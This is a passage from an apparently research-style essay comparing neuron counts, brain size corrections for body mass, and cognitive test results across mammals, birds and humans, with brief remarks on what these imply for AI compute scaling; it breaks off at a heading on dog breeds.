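| Animal | Whole brain | Cortex (pallium in birds) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 86 billion | 16 billion | Suspension |
| Chimpanzee | about 27 billion | 6–7 billion | Primate rule for the whole brain, suspension for the cortex |
| African elephant | 257 billion | 5.6 billion | Suspension, one animal |
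| Parrot with the most neurons | 3.1 billion | about 1.9 billion | Suspension for the whole brain, estimate for the pallium |
| Minke whale | 57 billion | 3.2 billion | Suspension, one animal |
| Orca | no count | 4.7 billion | Rule for even-toed hoofed mammals |
| Long-finned pilot whale | no count | 37 billion, or about 3 billion | Sections of ten brains, or the rule for even-toed hoofed mammals |

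### Elephants and the cerebellum

Elephants have more neurons than people only because they have more in the cerebellum. If intelligence depends on the number of cortical neurons, it is not puzzling that elephants have larger brains than people without being more intelligent.

Herculano-Houzel and colleagues originally proposed that cognitive ability increases with the number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum combined. By that measure an elephant should be far cleverer than a person, so after counting its neurons they revised the hypothesis to include only the cortex. Some independent evidence supports the change. The ratio of cerebellar to cortical neurons is fairly constant in most mammals, which suggests that the two regions work together, and the elephant's extra cerebellar neurons have no matching cortical neurons to work with.

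The ratio is also unusual in the minke whale, which has 17 cerebellar neurons for every cortical neuron, and the brown bear, which has 37. A shortage of cortical neurons accounts for much of the bear's high ratio, so a high ratio doesn't always mean that the cerebellum is doing extra work for the body.

The regions outside the cortex and cerebellum include the brainstem and other structures that carry signals from the senses and to the muscles, so they bear more directly on whether large bodies need more neurons. An elephant has about 700 million neurons in these regions, the same as a person. The minke whale had 88 million, although the species averages nearly 7 tonnes. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues suggest the number is so low because whales have no limbs. Larger bodies evidently don't need more neurons in these regions, though parts of the cortex and cerebellum also sense and move the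 body.

### The dispute over whales

*Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* (Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues, 2014) estimates that long-finned pilot whales, which are large dolphins, have an average of 37.2 billion neurons in the neocortex, the layered sheet that makes up most of the cortex. The estimate is based on sections from ten whales and is almost twice the human number from the same kind of count. The paper concludes that the number of cortical neurons cannot explain why people are cleverer than whales.

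Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues think such counts are far too high. An earlier team used sections to estimate 12.8 billion cortical neurons in the minke whale. Their own count, made from a suspension, was 3.2 billion, close to the 3.4 billion that the non-primate rule predicts for a cortex of that mass. The primate rule predicts 35.9 billion. They attribute the difference between the two counts to sparse sampling. The earlier team examined 12 or 13 of more than 3,000 sections and counted at most 215 neurons per brain, probably less than one per counting frame.

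Sparse sampling isn't a full explanation, and it seems more likely that one of the methods is biased. If the counting frames are placed at random, counting few neurons makes an estimate noisy but doesn't push it consistently upward. Mortensen and colleagues counted about 198 neurons per whale and put their sampling error at 8%, and even the lowest of their ten estimates was 29 billion.

The stain is one possible source of the difference, because a neuron that didn't take up the antibody would be counted as another kind of cell. In defence of their method, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues note that their count of non-neuronal cells roughly matches the earlier one. They found 133 billion, of which they attribute about a third to blood vessels, against 98 billion glia (the brain's supporting cells) in the earlier study. But this agreement is too loose to show whether the stain missed neurons,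 because misclassifying all 9.6 billion disputed neurons would change the non-neuronal count by only about 7%.

The lower count is still more likely to be right. *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla* (2014) had already proposed that whales follow the rule for even-toed hoofed mammals, their closest living relatives. If the lower count came from a staining failure confined to whales, it would match that prediction only by coincidence. The pilot whale estimate also implies about 31,000 neurons per cubic millimetre (about a milligram of tissue), while the fractionator gives roughly 21,000 per milligram for human grey matter. A density higher than in humans would be surprising for a non-primate with such a large brain.

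Still, the evidence for the lower count comes from one minke whale, and no one has published an isotropic fractionator count for a pilot whale or an orca. If the rule for hoofed mammals holds for pilot whales and orcas, both have fewer cortical neurons than a chimpanzee. If Mortensen and colleagues are right, either pilot whales are much more intelligent than anyone has shown or their neurons contribute much less to intelligence than human neurons do.

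### Birds

Crows and parrots solve problems about as well as some primates with much larger brains, and their neuron counts may explain why. In *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain*, Olkowicz and colleagues (2016) used the fractionator to count neurons in 28 species. They found that parrots and songbirds have, on average, twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass. Parrots and the crow family also have an unusually large share of their neurons in the pallium, the region that corresponds to the mammalian cortex.

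*Bird Brains Have Numerous Neurons* (Lewis, 2016) gives maximum counts of 3.14 billion neurons for parrots and 2.17 billion for songbirds. It describes these as counts for the pallium, but they are probably whole-brain totals, since it pairs them with the twofold advantage over primates that Olkowicz and colleagues report for whole brains. According to *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit*, parrots have about 1.6 neurons in the pallium for every one in the cerebellum, compared with 0.26 in mammals. Applying the parrot ratio to the 3.14 billion total gives the table's figure of about 1.9 billion pallial neurons, compared with 1.7 billion neurons in the cortex of a rhesus macaque.

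But bird and primate neurons may not be equivalent. *Neural Processes Underlying Tool Use in Humans, Macaques, and Corvids* argues that birds lack pyramidal neurons, the cells that send long fibres between distant parts of the mammalian cortex, and so would need more neurons for the same computation. *Bird brains*, however, suggests that small, densely packed neurons can communicate more quickly.

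### Packing density and conduction speed

In a review that *Neurons And Intelligence* quotes at length, Ursula Dicke and Gerhard Roth argue that intelligence in mammals correlates best with a combination of four factors: the number of cortical neurons, how densely they are packed, the distance between them, and the speed at which their fibres conduct signals. The last three affect how quickly neurons can exchange signals. Humans come first on this combined measure, followed by the great apes and then monkeys. Elephants and whales score much lower because their neurons are far apart and their fibres have only thin sheaths of myelin, the fatty insulation that speeds up signals.

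Packing density has a modest effect on the distance between neurons. Human grey matter has about 5.9 times as many neurons per milligram as an elephant's. Distance varies as the cube root of the volume per neuron, so neighbouring neurons are about 1.8 times as far apart in the elephant. The elephant's slower fibres and the greater distance across its whole brain add to the signal delay.

Dicke and Roth's account could explain why a pilot whale with 37 billion cortical neurons isn't cleverer than a person. But their measure combines four factors that tend to vary together, so it is hard to tell from a few groups of animals how much each contributes. Delay is also different from operations per second. A brain with slow connections takes longer to complete a chain of dependent steps, but it can carry out just as many operations in parallel.

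### Why a neuron is a poor unit of compute

A neuron count is only the first of four numbers needed to estimate a brain's computation:

operations per second = neurons × synapses per neuron × firings per synapse per second × operations per firing

The number of synapses varies enormously between types of neuron. The cerebellum's small neurons are mostly granule cells, which typically receive signals through only about four inputs each. *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying the Evolution of Connectivity in the Human Cortex* gives about 8,000 synapses for a pyramidal neuron in the upper layers of a mouse's cortex, and cites estimates three to four times higher for humans. By that measure, one human pyramidal neuron has as many inputs as several thousand granule cells. (A granule cell's output fibre can contact hundreds of other cells, so the cerebellum has far more synapses in total than the granule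 cells' inputs alone would suggest.)

These figures also cast doubt on the usual total of 100 trillion synapses for the human brain. If all 16 billion cortical neurons had 24,000 synapses each, the cortex alone would have nearly 400 trillion, about four times that total. Many cortical neurons probably have fewer, but using an average from one cell type can easily make an estimate wrong by a factor of several.

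Cortex with a low density of neurons can still be richly connected. *Of mice and men* (2025) compares model patches of human and mouse cortex with the same radius. The human patch is more than four times as thick but has slightly fewer neurons, and its pyramidal cells form strongly connected groups. But larger brains don't always have better-connected neurons. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues cite evidence that cortical neurons have fewer branches and fewer spines (the small bumps where many synapses form) in the minke whale than in the giraffe, whose brain is only about a quarter as heavy.

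Energy use is an indirect measure of how active neurons are. Herculano-Houzel divided the brain's glucose consumption by its number of neurons in mice, rats, squirrels, macaques, baboons and humans. Glucose use per neuron varied by a factor of only 1.4, although the number of neurons varied by a factor of about 1,200. Signalling between neurons accounts for most of the cortex's energy use, so if each signal uses about the same amount of energy, cortical neurons in these species send signals at roughly similar rates. A neuron with more synapses would then use each one less often. Scientific American likewise reports that neurons in larger brains fire less often.

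This is the best argument for treating cortical neurons as roughly interchangeable, but it depends on six species, all rodents or primates. It may not extend to whales. All of the minke whale's cortical neurons contain a protein associated with producing heat, compared with about 35% in its hoofed relatives, so some of the whale neurons' energy may go into keeping the brain warm.

The argument also doesn't extend from one brain region to another. Herculano-Houzel found that a cortical neuron uses 10 to 20 times as much energy as a cerebellar one. If her average figures also hold for elephants, an elephant's cortex and cerebellum together use about as much energy as a person's, despite having three times as many neurons. This suggests that the elephant's lead in compute is much smaller than its lead in neurons, although energy use isn't the same as computation.

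Neuron counts are more useful for comparing the same region in closely related animals than for estimating a brain's absolute number of operations per second. The human cortex has about ten times as many neurons as a macaque's, so it performs about ten times as many operations per second if the two species' neurons have similar numbers of synapses and similar firing rates. The neuron count adds the least uncertainty to an absolute estimate. The two human averages, 67 and 86 billion neurons, differ by a factor of 1.3, while plausible firing rates differ by a factor of 100.

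*Neurons And Intelligence* suggests that if AI systems work like animal brains, their abilities may grow roughly in proportion to computing power. The essay bases this on its ranking of species by cortical neurons, but a ranking doesn't measure how much cleverer one species is than another. The ranking would be the same if every tenfold increase in neurons added a fixed amount of ability, and the returns to compute would then be much lower.

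## Tests of cognition across species

Researchers can check whether a large body really takes up a large share of the brain by testing many species and asking which measure of the brain best predicts the scores. Most of the candidates fit one formula:

adjusted brain size = brain mass / (body mass)^c

With c = 0, this measure is absolute brain size. With c = 2/3, it ranks species in the same order as the encephalization quotient (EQ). The overhead premise predicts that some value of c well above zero will predict cognitive performance better than c = 0. The main alternative to both measures is the number of neurons in the cortex, which doesn't involve mass.

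### Primates

Psychologists have tested primates more than any other group of animals. In 2006 Robert Deaner and colleagues showed that some primate species consistently outperform others across a broad range of tasks, which let them give each species an overall score. In 2007 they tested how well eight measures of brain size predicted that score. According to Grand Valley State University's *Bigger Is Smarter!*, whole-brain size and neocortex size both predicted it well, but the measures that corrected for body size did not. *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates* describes this as the consistent finding of primate studies, which support either absolute brain size or the size of the neocortex relative to the rest of the brain as the predictor.

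Deaner thought some correction for body size was probably needed, because men have larger brains than women without any consistent difference in IQ, and because elephants and whales have larger brains than people. But he claimed that correcting for it completely is "almost certainly a mistake."

*A farewell to EQ* estimates how large the correction for body size should be. It compares adult males and females in primate species where one sex is much bigger. If the sexes are equally clever, the difference in their brain sizes shows how much extra brain comes with a larger body without improving cognition. The resulting c is about 0.27, and brain size corrected this way fits primate test results better than EQ does.

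The choice of c can reverse the ranking of capuchin monkeys and gorillas. Suppose a capuchin weighs 3 kilograms and has a 70-gram brain, while a gorilla weighs 120 kilograms and has a 500-gram brain. The gorilla's body is 40 times as heavy as the capuchin's, and its brain is about 7 times as heavy. EQ uses c = 2/3, so the gorilla would need a brain 40^(2/3), or nearly 12, times as heavy to equal the capuchin, and it ranks lower. *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* cites this pair as a failure of EQ because the animals' abilities don't match their quotients. With c = 0.27, the gorilla would need a brain only 2.7 times as heavy, so it ranks well above the capuchin.

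Under the smaller correction, a 5,000-kilogram elephant, which weighs 77 times as much as a 65-kilogram person, would need a brain 77^0.27, or about 3.2, times as heavy as the person's. That is roughly 4,400 grams, and the elephant's brain weighs 4,700. An exponent estimated from primates may not hold for elephants, but if it does, the demands of the body aren't enough to explain why elephants are less clever than people. The low density of neurons in the elephant's cortex is a more likely explanation.

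Brain size is also hard to separate from body size in primates. *Whatever you want* notes that body size alone accounts for more than 90% of the variation in brain size between primate species. A ranking by absolute brain size is therefore close to a ranking by body size, and anything else that goes with a large body could contribute to the correlation. Lifespan is one possibility. Carel van Schaik, a co-author of the 2007 study, suggests that larger animals gain more from being clever because they live longer and have more time to use what they learn.

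### Self-control in 36 species

When results from separate experiments are combined, differences between procedures can be mistaken for differences between species. MacLean, Hare and colleagues (2014) avoided this in *The Evolution of Self-Control* by giving the same two tasks to 567 animals from 36 species of mammals and birds.

In the A-not-B task, an animal finds food in container A three times in a row. It then sees the food go into A again and watches the experimenter move it to container B. The animal fails if it searches in A. In the cylinder task, the animal learns to take food from the open end of an opaque tube. The experimenter then uses a transparent tube for ten trials. The animal fails a trial if it reaches straight for the food and hits the wall. Twenty-seven species did the first task, 32 did the second and 23 did both. Species that did well on one tended to do well on the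 other (correlation 0.53).

Absolute brain volume explained between 43% and 60% of the variation between species in the cylinder scores and in the average of the two tasks. EQ explained 33% of the variation in the average, while residual brain volume, the distance of a species above or below a regression line, explained only 3%. Both measures are supposed to remove the effect of body size, and they differ mainly in the line they use. Deaner, Nunn and van Schaik (2000), in *Comparative Tests of Primate Cognition*, had already warned that different scaling methods give different results. Among the 13 non-primate species, absolute volume was again the best predictor, and EQ explained less than 1% of the variation.

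These results, except for the elephant's, count against a large correction for the body. The Asian elephant had the largest brain in the sample and the lowest score on the A-not-B task. Brain volume strongly predicted scores on that task only when MacLean and colleagues left the elephant out. In Nautilus' *The Paradox of the Elephant Brain*, Herculano-Houzel suggests that elephants may not have enough neurons in the front of the cortex for such decisions. That may be right, but leaving the elephant out removes some of the best evidence for distinguishing the two hypotheses, because its brain and body are both enormous.

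Among primates, dietary breadth (the number of kinds of food a species eats) predicted species' average scores better than brain volume did. Its independent effect was 59%, against 28% for brain volume, and together they explained about 80% of the variation. A varied diet might select for flexible behaviour, or it might just make a large brain easier to feed.

*Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals* goes further with the same data. It argues that only monkeys and apes have this kind of self-control, because no other group did better than chance on the A-not-B task. But the comparison included only three bird species and one rodent, so it could easily have missed a real ability. The paper also cites the lack of a correlation between self-control and brain size in other mammals, but MacLean and colleagues did find a significant correlation for non-primates on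 the cylinder task.

Psychologists also disagree about what the two tasks measure. *The comparative science of "self-control"* argues that the results reveal little about how self-control evolved. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* uses "self-control" only for turning down a small reward now in favour of a larger one later. The cylinder task only requires an animal to hold back a movement, a much simpler skill that may be a poor guide to planning or reasoning.

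### Carnivores and a puzzle box

The best experimental evidence in favour of correcting for body size comes from carnivores. Zoologists put food in steel-mesh boxes scaled to each animal's size and offered them to 140 zoo animals from 39 species. Forty-nine of the animals (35%) opened a box. Bears did best, with 9 out of 13 succeeding, followed by the raccoon family with 7 out of 13. None of the five members of the mongoose family succeeded. Successful animals became faster with repetition, so they were probably learning how the box worked and not just forcing it.

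Species with large brains for their body mass did significantly better (p = 0.013). When the researchers removed body mass from the model, brain volume no longer significantly predicted success (p = 0.14). *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* emphasizes that carnivores with larger absolute brains also tended to do better, but a trend that weak could be due to chance.

The model also gives a rough estimate of c. Its coefficients are 8.5 for brain volume and −4.6 for body mass. If both variables are on logarithmic scales, two species have the same chance of success when their brain volumes are proportional to body mass to the power 4.6/8.5, or 0.54. This estimate is very imprecise, because the plausible range for the body-mass coefficient runs from −9.2 to almost zero. The table compares it with the other corrections by showing how much larger an animal's brain must be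 to match an animal a tenth of its weight.

| Correction for body size | c | Brain needed at ten times the body mass |
|---|---|---|
| None (absolute brain size) | 0 | the same |
| Males and females within primate species | 0.27 | 1.9 times |
| Carnivore puzzle box | 0.54 | 3.5 times |
| EQ | 0.67 | 4.6 times |

The carnivore figure suggests that a large body needs a lot of brain tissue to run it, but it may overstate how much. Outside the primates, larger brains also have fewer neurons per gram, so correcting for body mass may partly correct for neuron density.

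Neuron counts give this explanation mixed support. Science News Explores' *Dog wins tally of nerve cells in the outer wrinkles* reports that a brown bear's cortex is about ten times as big as a cat's but has roughly the same number of neurons, about 250 million. If neuron count determined success, bears should have done about as well as cats, but they did much better. Raccoons fit the neuron hypothesis, since they have as many neurons as a dog in a brain the size of a cat's. Benson-Amram, who led the puzzle-box experiment, cautions that raccoons are also very dexterous. Her team's measure of dexterity narrowly missed statistical significance as a predictor of success (p = 0.08), so it is unclear whether dexterity helped.

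### Neurons as the predictor

In *Embodied (Embrained?) Cognitive Evolution, at Last!*, Herculano-Houzel argues that researchers should stop using brain size to predict cognition, whether or not they correct it for body mass. She says her 2017 review of the evidence showed that the number of neurons in the cortex best predicts differences in performance between species. In her view, the correction for body mass adds noise and favours small animals.

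Crows are the most persuasive evidence against using brain size to predict cognitive performance across species. Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws have far smaller brains than great apes but did as well on the cylinder task. *Bird brains* notes that absolute brain size still predicted performance when researchers compared birds only with other birds. We would expect this if brain size tracks the number of neurons among birds but not between birds and mammals.

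The same result is hard to explain with the neuron hypothesis, though. Crows are songbirds, and even the songbird with the most neurons has only about a third as many in its whole brain as a chimpanzee has in its cortex. If performance depended on neuron number, the crows should have matched macaques and fallen short of apes. The cylinder task may be too easy to separate crows from apes. *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird* reports that even a small songbird does well on it. Another comparison, of apes, crows and pigeons in five areas of cognition, concluded that neuron number poorly predicts how well animals eventually perform, though it may predict how fast they learn and how readily they adapt a rule to a new situation.

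Biologists carried out a larger test on wild birds in 2022. They compiled neuron counts, many of them new, for 111 species and compared them with a database of more than 4,400 published reports of birds eating a new food or using a new feeding technique. Well-studied birds generate more reports, so the analysis adjusted for the number of papers about each species. It also accounted for range, migration, city living and shared ancestry. Among the 99 species with usable data on innovation, those with more neurons innovated more. The number of neurons in the pallium predicted innovation better than the number in the brainstem, which is less directly involved in cognition.

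The relationship held whether or not the model included body mass, so this study doesn't favour absolute measures over relative ones, but it offers a way to reconcile them. As crows and parrots evolved larger bodies, they added pallial neurons unusually fast, so their brains became large both in absolute terms and for their bodies. A bird whose brain is large only because its body is large has fewer neurons than its brain size would suggest. The ostrich, for example, has the largest brain of any bird but no reputation for remarkable cognition, according to *High associative neuron numbers could drive cognitive performance* (2022).

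Other work on birds also supports both absolute and relative measures of brain size. *Behavioral flexibility* describes earlier studies in which bird orders with larger forebrains for their body size innovated more. *Problem-solving skills are predicted by technical innovations in the wild* reports that songbirds' problem-solving performance in captivity rose with both absolute and relative brain size.

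### Birds and primates with equal numbers of neurons

Comparing birds with primates also helps test whether intelligence depends on a particular brain design. Their last common ancestor lived more than 300 million years ago. The mammalian neocortex has six layers, while the bird pallium groups most of its neurons into clusters. If primates were much cleverer than birds with the same number of neurons, that would suggest evolution needed a rare and superior design to produce high intelligence.

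AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, made such a comparison in *Investigation into the relationship between neuron count and intelligence* (2019). The researchers chose two animals with about 3 billion neurons, the squirrel monkey and the blue-and-yellow macaw, and two with about half as many, the owl monkey and the grey parrot. They collected reports of how each animal and its close relatives behave in the wild and removed details that would identify the animal as a bird or a primate. Then 83 participants, including online crowd workers, rated how intelligent the behaviour seemed in each area of life and how relevant each area was to intelligence.

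The participants judged the two animals with larger brains and more neurons to be more intelligent overall, but did not rate either primates or birds above the other. Their higher ratings for those two animals depended mainly on tool use, which observers had recorded in both of them and neither of the others. Other results were mixed. Owl monkeys are active at night, so observers could easily have missed some of their behaviour. Tests of patience gave the opposite result for the parrots. In *Intra- and interspecific variation in self-control capacities of parrots*, African greys did better than several species of macaw at waiting for a better reward.

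AI Impacts defends the use of amateur judges by pointing out that people can estimate one another's intelligence moderately well. Ratings by acquaintances correlate at about 0.3 with test scores, and ratings by spouses at about 0.6. These correlations don't show that people can judge an unfamiliar species from a written description, and AI Impacts had no animal test scores to check the ratings against.

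The tie between birds and primates is still useful because it agrees with the laboratory work on crows. At least two arrangements of the cortex can support fairly sophisticated behaviour, so six layers are probably not essential. But the two arrangements share several features, so they are only weak evidence about how many others would work. AI Impacts notes that pyramidal cells, the most common type in the mammalian cortex, are also common in the bird pallium and go back to an early vertebrate ancestor, although anatomists disagree about whether birds have them. *Why birds are smart* (2024) identifies four features that birds and mammals evolved separately, including large numbers of neurons in the areas that combine information and a region similar to the prefrontal cortex, and suggests that these features may be hard to replace.

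### Apes and young children

Comparisons that combine many tasks into one score can hide large differences between kinds of ability. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and children aged about two and a half. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on physical tasks, which covered space, quantities and causality. The children did far better on social tasks, such as learning a solution by watching someone else. Researchers have since given the tests to other primates, including lemurs in *The lemur baseline*.

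A child of that age already has a much larger brain than an adult chimpanzee. If brain size raised every ability equally, the children should have been ahead on both kinds of task. But they had years of development left, so the near tie on physical tasks is weak evidence of what a mature human brain can do. The social tasks may also have favoured the children, because the experimenters were human. The experiment is better evidence that abilities develop at different rates than that a larger brain improves abilities in general.

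### Are the tests fair?

An animal can fail a test because its body is unsuited to the task, it fears the apparatus or it isn't hungry. Researchers have tried to limit such problems by scaling the equipment to the animal and letting it practise the required movement first. MacLean and colleagues also had different research teams test the same species at different sites, and the results correlated closely (0.95 for the cylinder task and 0.87 for the A-not-B task). The scores are therefore unlikely to mostly reflect one laboratory's habits or the mood of a few animals. They could still be biased against a particular kind of body, because that bias would appear at every site.

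Behaviour in the wild provides a more independent check, and it suggests that the tests measure something that matters outside the laboratory. Researchers have also reported more innovation, tool use and deception in nature among the primate species that did better in MacLean and colleagues' experiments. In the songbird study, species that had invented more feeding techniques in the wild were better at solving problems in captivity, although species that had only tried more new foods were not.

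Skilled movement may also improve an animal's results in both tests and field reports. *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes* cites evidence of larger brains in primates that handle objects in more complex ways. If larger brains give primates better control of their hands, they could do better on tasks that involve handling objects without reasoning any better. This matters particularly for AI, because the extra brain tissue would then have raised the score by improving control of the body.

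All great apes have large brains and do well on many tests, but they inherited much of this from common ancestors, so each ape species isn't a separate piece of evidence. Most recent studies, including those on self-control, carnivores and bird innovation, use regressions that take the evolutionary tree into account. This prevents researchers from overstating the evidence, but there are still few independent cases because very large brains evolved only a small number of times.

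Logan, Avin and colleagues argue in *Beyond Brain Size* that terms such as "intelligence" and "complex cognition" are too poorly defined to measure systematically, and that a change in behaviour may depend on a small part of the brain without affecting total brain size. They recommend studying specific behaviours in closely related species. In one analysis, for example, the size of the hippocampus, a region important for memory, predicted overall performance better than whole-brain size did. They also compare brains with machine learning systems, where a better algorithm can improve performance more than additional hardware does. Two species with the same number of neurons could perform differently for a similar reason.

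Herculano-Houzel agrees that researchers need to look inside the brain, but she thinks comparisons across distant species are still worthwhile if they use neuron counts. The agreement between field and laboratory results supports her on this point. Even so, *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals* concludes that the hypothesis that brain size predicts cognitive ability "remains highly controversial" after decades of research.

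### A ranking or a rate of return

In the simple model of returns to compute, the slope k is the ability an animal gains from a tenfold increase in brain size. Estimating k requires a scale on which equal differences represent equal gains in ability, and the percentage of successful trials isn't such a scale. Suppose that species with brains of 10, 100 and 1,000 grams succeed on 50%, 75% and 90% of trials. The gain falls from 25 percentage points to 15, which looks like diminishing returns. But the odds of success triple with each tenfold increase in brain size, from 1 to 3 to 9, so the proportional effect on the odds is constant. These success rates alone can't establish which scale is right. A score also can't exceed 100%, so the curve must eventually flatten on an easy task, however much cleverer the larger-brained animals are.

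The other studies have the same difficulty. The puzzle-box model gives a slope, but its units are the log odds of opening one kind of steel box. The bird study counts published reports of new behaviour, and nobody knows whether a species with twice as many reports is twice as clever. Tests of number sense come closest to a common scale. Researchers can model an animal's sense of quantity as a noisy position on an internal number line and compare that noise across species. This would give a meaningful rate of improvement for one skill, but there is no reason to expect reasoning or language to improve at the same rate.

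These tests can therefore be used to rank species, but not to estimate how much ability increases with each tenfold increase in brain size. Even the ranking is coarse. AI Impacts found that laboratory tests reliably showed a difference in intelligence between two primates only when their brain sizes differed by at least about a factor of two. The correction for body size, c, is easier to estimate because it depends only on which animals perform equally well, not on how much better one is than another. Primate tests favour a value well below the two-thirds that EQ assumes, while the carnivore data are consistent with almost anything from no correction to a full one.

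## Differences and experiments within a single species

Species differ in many ways besides brain size, including their senses, limbs and density of neurons, so comparisons between them don't isolate the effect of brain size. Two people or two guppies are alike in nearly all of these respects, so comparing them comes closer to showing what extra brain tissue does. *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes* argues that comparisons within a species are especially convincing because sensory and motor abilities don't vary systematically within a species. If larger-brained individuals score higher on cognitive tests, better eyes or defter hands are an unlikely explanation. The essay cites correlations between brain size and cognitive performance in humans, chimpanzees and chestnut-headed thrushes.

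Brain size varies little within a species. About 19 people in 20 have a brain within 20% of the average size, so human data show the returns to brain size only over a narrow range. The returns to a tenfold increase could be quite different.

### Brain volume and IQ

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) first allowed psychologists to measure living brains accurately. The first MRI study, in 1991, found a correlation of 0.51 between brain volume and IQ in 40 college students. Larger samples brought the estimate down. Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022), in *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, combined 194 independent samples with more than 26,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24. Researchers disagree about which samples to include and how to correct them, so the team repeated the analysis for hundreds of reasonable combinations of these choices.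 The results ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, and three-quarters of them were no higher than 0.26.

Gignac and Bates argued in 2017 for a much higher figure, about 0.40. They reanalysed 32 samples of healthy people and found a correlation of 0.31 overall, 0.21 in studies with the crudest IQ tests and 0.39 in those with the best. Pietschnig and colleagues object that these were only about a fifth of the samples available at the time. Gignac and Bates are probably right that poor tests lower the measured correlation, since the 2022 analysis also found stronger correlations with better measures of general ability. But selective publication inflates estimates. Nave, Jung and colleagues (2019), in *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?*, point out that in an earlier meta-analysis the correlation was 0.30 in published reports and only 0.17 in unpublished results.

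Nave and colleagues avoided that problem by registering their analysis in advance and using one large sample from the UK Biobank, a health study of British volunteers. Among 13,608 adults over 40, brain volume correlated at 0.19 with scores on a reasoning test, after adjustment for age, sex, height, socioeconomic status and genetic ancestry. The test had only 13 questions and a two-minute limit, and people's scores on different occasions correlated at 0.60 to 0.69. Correcting for that unreliability would raise the 0.19 to at most about 0.24. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* (Cox, Ritchie and colleagues, 2019) used four tests on a later release of the same data and found a correlation of 0.276 between brain volume and general intelligence.

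The last column of the table shows the difference in IQ that goes with a difference of one standard deviation in brain volume. It is the correlation multiplied by 15, the standard deviation of IQ scores.

| Estimate | People | Correlation | IQ points per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First MRI study (1991) | 40 | 0.51 | 7.7 |
| Gignac and Bates (2017) | 1,758 | 0.31 | 4.7 |
| Nave and colleagues | 13,608 | 0.19 | 2.9 |
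| Cox and colleagues | up to 18,426 | 0.28 | 4.1 |
| Pietschnig and colleagues | over 26,000 | 0.24 | 3.6 |

The average brain volume in Cox and colleagues' sample was 1,168 millilitres, with a standard deviation of 111 millilitres, or 9.5%. Part of that spread comes from sex, since men's brains are larger than women's by about 1.4 standard deviations. Within each sex, the standard deviation is just under 8%. Cox and colleagues' correlation between brain volume and intelligence is corrected for sex, so the smaller figure is the right one to use with it. People whose brains are 8% larger than the average for their sex therefore score about 4 IQ points higher on average.

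### From a correlation to the effect of more tissue

A correlation of 0.19 means that brain volume accounts for less than 4% of the variation in test scores. The Biobank researchers told Penn Today that other factors account for 98% of it, since the adjustments lower brain volume's share further. The share of variation that a factor explains depends on how much the factor varies, so a small share doesn't mean that adding brain tissue does almost nothing. If everyone had the same brain volume, it would explain none of the variation in IQ, but doubling it might still make a large difference. The number of points per 8% is more informative for judging returns to brain size.

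That number could be too high because other things raise both brain volume and IQ, probably including good nutrition and health care in childhood. Age could also inflate it, because a 70-year-old's brain volume reflects tissue lost as well as tissue grown, and a disease that shrinks the brain can also lower test scores. Cox and colleagues found that a combination of brain measures explained 13.6% of the variation in intelligence among older participants but only 5.4% among the middle-aged, perhaps because older brains differ more in how much they have deteriorated. But Pietschnig and colleagues found that the correlation between intelligence and brain volume alone holds across age groups.

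The correlation could also be too low. Noisy tests weaken any correlation, and so do samples of university students, because their IQs cover a narrow range. Brain volume may be only a rough measure of whatever matters, such as the number of neurons. Adjusting for socioeconomic status can remove part of a real effect if larger brains help people do well in school and get better jobs.

The comparison between men and women is harder to interpret. Men's brains are about 11% larger, so the relationship between brain size and scores within each sex would predict that men score nearly 6 points higher. They don't, which is partly why Deaner thought that brain size needed some correction for the body. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* suggests instead that other features of the brain's structure and connections make up for the difference in size. Both explanations fit the averages.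 Nave and colleagues' finding that larger brains go with higher scores is easier to interpret because they adjusted for height, and people of the same height should have bodies that make similar demands on the brain.

### Siblings and genes

Siblings grow up in the same home with the same parents, so comparing them removes many of the other possible causes of a correlation between head size and intelligence. It also removes the effect of mate choice. If clever people tended to marry people with large heads, their children would inherit genes for both, and the two traits would be correlated in the population even if neither affected the other. But each child gets a random half of each parent's genes, so a child who inherits a parent's genes for a large head is no more likely than a sibling to inherit that parent's genes for high intelligence.

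Early sibling studies, with fewer than 100 people each, found no tendency for the sibling with the larger brain to score higher on intelligence tests. In *The causal influence of brain size on human intelligence*, Lee, McGue and colleagues (2019) studied 1,022 people with MRI scans and found a within-family correlation of 0.18 between brain size and intelligence. In a second sample of 2,698 people, they found a correlation of 0.19 between head circumference and IQ. Both figures are corrected for measurement error. The early studies were probably too small, since a study of 100 people would miss a true correlation of 0.18 more than half the time. The within-family correlation is somewhat lower than most estimates for the whole population, so shared background may explain part of the population correlation, but not most of it.

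Siblings can still differ in ways that affect both brain size and IQ, such as a serious childhood illness. Lee and Morris (2025) describe a genetic test that helps to rule this out. If a larger brain raises intelligence, a gene variant that enlarges the brain should also raise intelligence. But a variant that raises intelligence needn't enlarge the brain, because it can work in other ways, such as improving how synapses adjust. The data show this asymmetry. The 24 sites in the genome most strongly linked to brain volume all affected IQ in the same direction, which would happen by chance about once in 17 million tries. Of 243 sites strongly linked to IQ, only 151 (62%) affected brain volume in the same direction.

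Lee and Morris add that the pattern weakens when larger studies identify more genetic sites associated with brain size. They think the true cause may be something roughly correlated with brain volume, possibly the number of neurons in certain regions. Another genetic study, *Mendelian randomization suggests that head circumference, but not birth weight and length*, links variants for a larger head in infancy to higher intelligence, but finds no evidence of such a link for variants that make newborns heavier or longer. This suggests that brain growth matters, rather than growth of the whole body.

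Brain size therefore probably has a causal effect on IQ. If the sibling correlation is about right, the effect is just under 3 IQ points for each standard deviation of brain size. Applying that slope to AI compute would mean extrapolating far beyond the human range.

### Dog breeds

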